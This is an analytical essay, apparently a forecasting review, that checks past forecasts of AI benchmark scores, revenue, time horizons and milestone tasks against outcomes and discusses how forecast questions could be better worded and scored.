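The comments on Steinhardt's report show two weaknesses of questions that depend on published scores. One contestant had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Someone less scrupulous could have used that knowledge to look like an excellent forecaster. Commenters also disagreed about whether to count a later MATH score of 84.3%, which GPT-4 achieved with a tool for running code. Some objected that the human test-takers had no calculators, but others found no rule against such tools in the Metaculus question. That question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025 and was still awaiting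 resolution in October.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its questions included the MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. Minerva's result came out during the first round, in which the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above Minerva's score. The AI experts' forecasts were higher, either because they had heard the news in time or because they had expected more to begin with.

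Both groups revised their forecasts, and both still expected too little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had put on the outcomes:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

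If each figure for the three benchmark scores is the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions. The experts' three figures average 30%, and the superforecasters' average 12%. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 30% or less on three questions about one time in eight, and 12% or less fewer than one time in a hundred. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the true chances are higher, but the evidence is still much stronger against the superforecasters' distributions than against the experts'.

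Overall, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, most of which were not about AI benchmarks. Individual participants were no more accurate than rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that moved slowly. On MATH, however, a forecast of no change would have done very badly.

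The participants overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. The participants also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

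### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a newsletter, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior, with unusually high expectations of AI. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

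| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
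| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

The later starting figures date from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model, partway through the survey. The FrontierMath median for all forecasts was within a point of the result, but only because the survey happened to include forecasts from before and after the announcement in about the right proportions. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30 points too low, and o3 had already passed it by the end of 2024. The median of the later forecasts was about 10 points too high.

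The starting and final figures for the FrontierMath question also came from different sources. The starting 24% was OpenAI's own figure for o3, while the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was 18.7%. A forecaster who expected a gain of 20 points would have forecast 44% from the published start, but about 39% from Epoch AI's figure.

A correction to an AI result on OSWorld moved it from below the human score to just above it. Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The correction doubled the median forecast's error from about 6 to 13 points. Computer-science students had completed 72.4% of the tasks, according to Binksmith and colleagues, so a graded forecast with "human level" set at that score would have resolved to no on the original figure and to yes on the corrected one. Even the yes would have been doubtful,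 because the students had worked on the tasks before a July 2025 update changed most of them.

The survey asked for a single median forecast on RE-Bench, but not for the probability of matching a median or 90th-percentile human expert. Within eight hours, those experts scored 0.66 and 1.22 respectively. The result of 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is well above the first score but below the second. It covers only five of the seven tasks named in the question, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher if anyone had tested them in time. Some respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of about 1.8, apparently without checking it.

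Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench most. Epoch AI concludes from their written reasons that many relied on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. Cotra notes on Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks it had set up from the benchmark's 40.

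SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five where the median forecast was too high. Respondents reasoned that developers train their models with this benchmark in mind, and that scores usually rise quickly to the top once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, because it estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and models had collectively solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than Epoch AI had estimated. If those faults put the ceiling near 84%, models could have reached the median forecast of 88% only by memorizing answers.

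### Revenue and public concern

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was too low by almost half, partly because its starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' total was closer to $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the December figure and closed roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

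Misreading the question was probably a smaller problem. The question was about annualized revenue, meaning the latest month's revenue times twelve, which is higher than the year's total when a company is growing fast. Of 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two meant the full year, and the rest were unclear. Cotra, who forecast $17 billion, did confuse the two, but concluded that it hardly mattered because she had multiplied the starting figure by her expected growth.

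By contrast, respondents overestimated the growth in public concern, expecting it to more than quadruple when it rose by less than half. Those who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses and safety fears to take hold during the year. Shares this small are hard to forecast and also hard to measure, because 0.625% of a 1,000-person poll is about six people.

Cotra came third on the leaderboard, although she too somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She points out that this reverses the usual complaint that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness.

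### What the pooled coverage hides

On the five benchmarks, 557 of respondents' 684 valid 80% intervals (81.4%) contained the result, compared with 145 of 222 (65.3%) on revenue and public concern. Across all seven questions, the rate was 702 of 906, or 77.5%. That is close to 80%, but it suggests better judgement of uncertainty than respondents showed on revenue and public concern.

The 906 intervals also depend on only seven outcomes. If revenue had come in at $16 billion, most of the intervals that missed would have contained it, and the same forecasts would have looked well calibrated or even too cautious. Treating the intervals as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which might suggest that respondents were slightly overconfident. Counting each question as one observation gives an average coverage of 76.7% with a standard error of about 4 points, which is compatible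 with both calibration and substantial overconfidence.

High coverage on one question can also come from intervals that were centred near the outcome, even if their width was poorly judged. The figures cover only the minority who gave intervals, who may have thought harder about uncertainty than the others. Epoch AI does not state whether the 85.8% for OSWorld refers to the original result or the corrected one.

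### Risk levels set by the company

Four further questions in the survey concerned the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. Under its framework of 2023, the company rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, before counting any safeguards. These ratings are ordered levels, so a full graded forecast would have given three threshold probabilities per area. The survey asked for one, the probability that the rating would rise by at least one step during 2025:

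| Area | Level in question | Median probability | Resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | at least medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy | at least medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | at least high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion | at least high | 40% | void |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion, which made the persuasion question void. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had already resolved to yes because of OpenAI's Deep Research and o3-mini. The new framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities under a different definition, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the weapons question too. Epoch AI's final table instead lists it as a yes, because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard of meaningfully helping people with only basic training to create a threat.

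That decision largely determines how good the forecasts look. With the weapons question included, the three medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. Respondents doubted that models would invent new kinds of weapon, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but gave too little weight to the other route, helping beginners.

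Forecasts like these also predict whether the company will report the capability. Suppose a respondent sees a 50% chance that a model will have the capability and an 80% chance that OpenAI will say so if it does. Ignoring the chance that OpenAI claims a capability the model lacks, the respondent should answer 40%. If the question later resolves yes, readers can't tell from that result which of the two estimates was too low.

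### Time horizons at the end of the scale

In January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% time horizon on METR's tasks, at 4 hours 49 minutes. A 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon reported by 31 December 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and she set her median higher in case progress had sped up.

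Within weeks, Cotra considered those numbers much too low. METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in a second post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That estimate alone is compatible with anything from hardly any improvement on Opus 4.5 to a more than tenfold one. She gave more weight to the individual tasks. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that would take a person longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours, if a horizon that long could be measured.

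METR probably can't fully settle Cotra's January forecast with its present tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. That settles her 20th percentile, 15 hours, but not her other two levels, 24 and 40 hours. A lower bound of 16 hours leaves two possible ranked probability scores for her forecast. The score is 0.11 if the true horizon in December is between 16 and 40 hours, and 0.31, nearly three times as bad, if it is above 40.

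Recording the limit as the result would be worse than leaving the question open. Suppose the true horizon is 90 hours but the official figure is the limit, 16 hours. Someone who forecast 16 hours would get a perfect score, and someone who forecast 100 would appear to be off by 84 hours, though the second forecast was far closer to the truth.

A fairer method merges everything above the limit into one band and scores only the probability of reaching that band. Linear interpolation gives Cotra's January forecast a 77% chance of at least 16 hours, which results in a Brier score of 0.05. The score remains proper if the organizer fixes the limit in advance, but it no longer distinguishes a forecaster who expected 20 hours from one who expected 200.

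Writing longer tasks might not fully solve the problem. Cotra argues that projects lasting months usually divide into pieces that different people can do in parallel, so a system that reliably handles two-week tasks might manage much longer projects by splitting them up. The 1,000-hour level might then require little more ability than the 100-hour level.

The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer than the 50% horizon because systems reach an 80% success rate only on shorter tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected it to grow to 3.4 hours by December. That growth is close to the long-run pace Cotra describes for the 50% horizon, so the forecast allows for little of the faster growth she came to expect. Both forecasts run until 31 December 2026 and were still open in early October.

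### Which way the forecasts missed

| Forecasts of benchmark scores | Results above the median | Results below the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypermind, for June 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| Steinhardt, for June 2023 | 1 | 1 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters alike | 3 | 0 |
| AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 4 | 1 |

Results were above the median forecast in 11 of 14 cases. But MATH and MMLU account for six of the 14, and two of the AI Digest results were only negligibly above the median, so the size of the errors is more informative than the count. On MATH and MMLU together, Hypermind's forecasters missed 72% of the improvement by June 2022. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, the errors add up to 25% of the improvement from the original starting figures.

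Forecasters may have learned from the early surprises, but a change in who was forecasting could produce the same pattern. Hypermind drew on general forecasters, while the AI Digest survey attracted people who already expected very fast progress. In the 2022 tournament, where general forecasters and AI experts answered the same questions, the experts were clearly closer on all four AI outcomes. But even the AI Digest respondents, who were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group, forecast revenue far too low.

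Reviews of this evidence tend to overstate how uniform the underestimation was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites Steinhardt's work from 2021 to 2023 as showing that AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated benchmark progress. But the 2021 contest did not collect forecasts from AI researchers as a group, and Steinhardt based his belief that they would have done worse on his own expectations and on conversations. Grey and Segerie write that the underestimation continued in the round for 2023, citing Steinhardt's percentiles, but one of those results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, which means he had expected slightly too much. The respondents who raised their FrontierMath forecasts after o3 also expected too much, by a larger margin of about 10 points.

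## How forecasts settled by judgement turned out

No published score shows whether an AI system can organize a wedding, so a forecast about it depends on someone's verdict. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by 31 December 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She reviewed all ten in another post on Planned Obsolescence (2026). These verdicts, as of 13 August, appear to be her latest:

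| Field | Easier task (about 80%) | Verdict | Harder task (about 20%) | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | reached | Match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2 | not reached |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | far from reached |
| Video | Make a four-minute video with a somewhat coherent plot | not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | not yet, but possible this year |
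| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | probably reached | Make a ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, that matches or beats a named favourite | not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | reached | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | ambiguous, but reached "in spirit" |

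Only the Olympiad task had an official score, and several AI systems got full marks on it in July. For Pokémon, Cotra had to decide what counts as playing as well as a child. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but it took about 112,000 steps over several months. Stronger evidence came from Fable, a newer Anthropic model, which finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Cotra thinks that is not far from a ten-year-old's time.

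She also compares how much computation the child and the model use, which was not part of her January wording. She roughly estimates that a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model performs 4 × 10¹¹ per token (a word or part of a word). On those figures, the model would have to process 2,500 tokens a second to use as much computation as the child.

Cotra's verdict on the visual novel depends more on what she thinks AI could do than on a demonstration. Some games on sale are advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but she suspects that their makers did much more than write a one-paragraph prompt. She thinks AI could meet her terms with a good general-purpose harness. Her January rules allow such verdicts, since they have friends who know the field judge tasks that are hard to test.

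In August Cotra relied heavily on two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable's assessment was that an AI agent had probably organized a children's party without anyone documenting it. Sol's assessment was doubtful, and Cotra leaned towards it. Fable's initial answer was also that AI had produced the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

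### Did the tasks arrive early?

Cotra's impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She made the forecasts on 14 January, so 211 of the 351 days to the deadline, or 60%, had passed by 13 August. If the chance of success is constant over time, an 80% chance by the deadline implies a 62% chance by 13 August, and a 20% chance implies 13%. Multiplying the elapsed time by 1.3 or 1.5 accounts for faster progress.

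| | Easier tasks | Harder tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected by 13 August, as forecast | 3.1 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Expected with progress 30% faster | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Expected with progress 50% faster | 3.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Reached, counting only clear cases | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reached, counting every doubtful case | 4 | 1 | 5 |

On the most natural reading of her verdicts, the visual novel and the mathematics paper count but the party doesn't, for a total of four, which is almost what she forecast. Even if the ten tasks were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the count is too imprecise to distinguish her original pace from one 50% faster. Her impression could still be right, because she also considered how close AI was to doing the remaining tasks.

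The timing of the review probably made progress look faster than it was. Cotra reviewed the forecasts because a series of mathematical results had convinced her that AI had completed one of the harder tasks. A review prompted by a success is more likely to find tasks completed ahead of forecast than a review held on a date chosen in January.

Other forecasts from the period give some support to her impression. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

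Cotra doesn't think the early milestones should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme ones. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. She notes that she chose the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

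### When the wording decides the verdict

The two posts give different conditions for Slay the Spire 2, a card-based computer game. In January the AI had to match "a top player", while the August post describes a top player who has been playing for 50 hours. The August condition is easier to meet, since top players presumably keep improving after 50 hours.

The difference between the two versions hasn't mattered so far. In one project, AI agents won 6 of 10 runs at the game's lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two steps higher. They used a harness built for the game, which Cotra's terms exclude. If a system reaches the 50-hour standard by December, the two versions could resolve differently. The forecast should then be judged by the January wording, because Cotra gave her 20% probability for that version of the task.

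In the August verdict on the birthday party, Cotra suggests that AI might manage it only at a higher cost than anyone would want to pay. A footnote in the January post makes this verdict clearer, because it allowed the AI a budget of roughly what a person would charge for the same work. A system that cost more than a human party planner would therefore fail, but parents finding the price too high would not be enough to fail it.

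Producing the mathematics paper requires an AI system to both do the mathematics and write it up. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. But several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. Zvi reported in the October newsletter *AI #189* that OpenAI had since released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. This strengthens the evidence that AI can do the mathematics, but doesn't show that an AI system can write a publishable paper by itself.

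Separate levels would have avoided the ambiguity. Cotra could have given one probability that AI proves a result worth publishing, and a lower one that it also writes the paper unaided. If AI completes four easier tasks and no harder ones, her average Brier score will be 0.10, but counting the paper as a success would raise it to 0.16.

### Two video levels too close together

Cotra considers the festival-quality film more or less an extension of the four-minute video. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing the video by December and a 20% chance of managing the film, which implies a 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% chance of the film if AI manages the video. In August she thought most of the film's difficulty might lie in creating a coherent four-minute scene, and concluded that she had set the two levels too close together.

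If she is right, the 25% was too low. If the conditional chance was 60%, for example, she should have given the film a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. She could have raised the probability in January or described a more difficult film.

### A forecast about an experiment nobody ran

A forecast with an exact score can also be impossible to settle. In June 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, then selected among them by how well they reproduced the worked examples. His *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) reports that this method solved 50% of a sample of the public test puzzles.

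He then forecast what a larger effort could achieve with the same model. Three top engineers would have a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to train GPT-4o further, and running their system could cost up to $100 per puzzle. He gave a 70% chance that it would beat typical workers on MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and a 35% chance that it would reach 85%.

Nobody knew how typical workers would score on the test puzzles. The available human score of 85% came from an easier set, and Greenblatt guessed that workers would score about 70% on the test set. If that guess is right, any system that reached 85% would also outscore the workers, and his forecasts imply that a system that outscored the workers would have an even chance of reaching 85%. He implied the same even chance when he forecast the results of running his own method on a future model with much better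 vision, giving 60% to outscoring the workers and 30% to reaching 85%.

Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 did much better than GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 82.8% on the 400 public test puzzles with less computation and 91.5% with more. The higher score passes 85%, but it cost $1,900 per puzzle, nineteen times Greenblatt's limit.

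The page lists the cheaper run at $167 per puzzle, also over the limit, but that figure seems to use an outdated token price. It implies about $600 per million tokens, while the other costs in the table imply $80. At $80, the run would have cost about $22 per puzzle. The price difference also explains why Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 per puzzle for o3's 76% score on the semi-private puzzles, while ARC Prize now lists $26.

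OpenAI's o3 could not settle Greenblatt's forecast, regardless of price, because that forecast was about a particular team working with GPT-4o. OpenAI used a different model, which it had trained on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. If nobody runs the experiment that a conditional forecast depends on, neither level resolves.

The result is still indirect evidence about his reasoning. o3, from the next wave of models, scored above his guess for typical workers and came within about two points of 85%, probably at an acceptable cost. But ARC Prize argued that o3's success required new ideas, and that GPT-4 could not have matched it with more computing power. That counts against high probabilities for GPT-4o, though less than it seems, because Greenblatt's engineers could have trained the model by rewarding successful answers and added ideas of their own.

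### The image bet

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a single-level bet about AI-generated images. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a request but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox the astronaut was holding. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes. *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a reader called Vitor, who replied that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as creating human-level AI.

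They bet $100 on five image requests, including a llama with a bell on its tail and a raven with a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available system would draw ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the five requests produced an image that was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

A system could win on these terms without being reliable. Suppose it draws each image correctly one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten images is correct is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. If the five requests are equally hard, the system has a 77% chance of winning the bet.

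Alexander claimed victory after three months. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* counts three successes for Google's Imagen, with robots replacing the people that Imagen refused to draw. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, asked his staff to judge the images. They accepted only one. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results:

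| Date | System | Successes out of five | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

People who forecast an early win had to predict how strictly Chen would judge as well as how much image models would improve. On Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), the community probability stood at 90%. The question resolved to no, which gives a Brier score of 0.81. Alexander cites 62% on prediction markets, which would score 0.38. DALL-E 3 fell one request short, so a graded forecast with levels at two, three and four successful requests would have given some credit to people who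 had expected progress.

### A level that separates the two claims

When Alexander declared victory in 2025, he described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality", meaning that it would combine the parts of a picture as requested. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the result showed mastery. The five requests had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their systems on them. Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. One request included a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and GPT-4o failed it four times in a row.

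Memorization probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Marcus found that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene with a scientist in a nightclub, a blue frisbee and a red basketball. Alexander found that it failed a more complicated request for a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects better planning to fix the problem. These examples suggest that GPT-4o could handle new scenes of moderate complexity but became unreliable as details were added.

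The bet could have included a higher level that tested this. On the day of the test, an independent critic would write 20 new requests, each containing at least six objects or relations and clear enough for a human illustrator to follow. The system would draw one image for each request and would need to get at least 18 right. If the results were independent, a system that succeeds 95% of the time would have a 92% chance of passing, while one that succeeds 70% of the time would have less than a 4% chance. To keep the levels nested, the system would also have to meet the terms of the original bet.

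In 2022 Alexander and Vitor could each have given a probability for both levels. GPT-4o would have reached the lower level in June 2025 but would probably have missed the higher one, judging by the failures that both Alexander and Marcus found. Marcus predicts that clear failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That prediction needs a similar test, because the number of failures a critic finds depends on how long the critic looks.

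### The 32 milestones of 2016

The 2016 AI Impacts survey offers more outcomes to check. It asked AI researchers about 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. For each task, they estimated the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.

In February 2023 Rethink Priorities published a grading of the median forecasts. The forecasts implied that about 9 tasks would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey. The grader allowed another year for a laboratory to do the work, and judged that AI had done 10 tasks.

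| Probability given by the experts | Tasks | Done by February 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

For the two larger groups, which had 20 and 7 tasks, linear interpolation between the stated years gives average probabilities of about 20% and 59%. AI achieved 30% and 43% of the tasks, respectively. These differences are small for so few tasks, so the forecasts look reasonably well calibrated.

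The experts were much worse at identifying which tasks would come first. Their average Brier score was 0.213, after the grader had rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Giving every task a probability of 29%, roughly the experts' average, would have scored 0.215.

Rethink Priorities is more positive about this, because randomly reassigning the forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But that score came from a single random assignment. The average across all possible assignments is 0.27, and about one in nine assignments scores at least as well as the experts did. The grader also multiplied the time to every forecast date by 1.5, which gave 0.26, and divided it by 1.5, which gave 0.29. These results support the experts' overall timing more than their ranking of the tasks.

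The grader warns that the verdicts are partly subjective and gives a 90% range of 7 to 15 for the number of tasks done. After discussion with readers, the grader reversed two verdicts, deciding that AI had not beaten the best players of the computer game StarCraft under fair conditions but could explain its moves in a game. These changes raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

The greater difficulty is that the experts in the survey forecast what would be feasible, while the grader could check only what someone had publicly done. The experts were confident that AI would soon beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The grader marked this forecast as a failure, but thinks no laboratory had seriously tried. If several tasks were feasible but untried, the experts underestimated progress more than the count of 9 against 10 suggests.

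### The same questions six years later

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander also graded the 2016 forecasts and at first called them "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one, Angry Birds, fell outside the experts' 90% intervals.

The equal numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because by 2023 a milestone expected in 2026 could have come early but could not yet be late. Rethink Priorities avoided this problem by comparing the number of tasks done by a given date with the number expected by then.

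In 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly different group of researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than these experts expected and none came later. None could have been late when he counted, because the earliest median date was 2024. His tables are also inconsistent on two tasks, transcribing speech and constructing new video views, which he marks as achieved when grading the 2016 survey but not when grading the 2022 one.

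Eight of the nine milestones fell outside the experts' 90% intervals, and some had happened before the survey. An AI program had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median forecast was that AI would play well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something AI had already done.

That explanation does not cover ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey ended. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. Even if each of the 29 remaining tasks had had a 10% chance of being achieved that early, we would expect only about three successes. But a single product met all five milestones, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between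 the order in which the experts expected AI to achieve the tasks and the order in which it did.

The predicted date of the median milestone moved only three years later between the surveys, which were six years apart. Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a delay that sounds reasonable for a task of a given difficulty, whatever the current state of AI. Someone who always answers "about six years" will look accurate if the task is done six years after one survey and badly wrong if it is done months after the next. If he is right, the good result of 2016 was partly luck. This fits the finding that those experts were right about how many tasks would be done but could barely tell which ones would come first.
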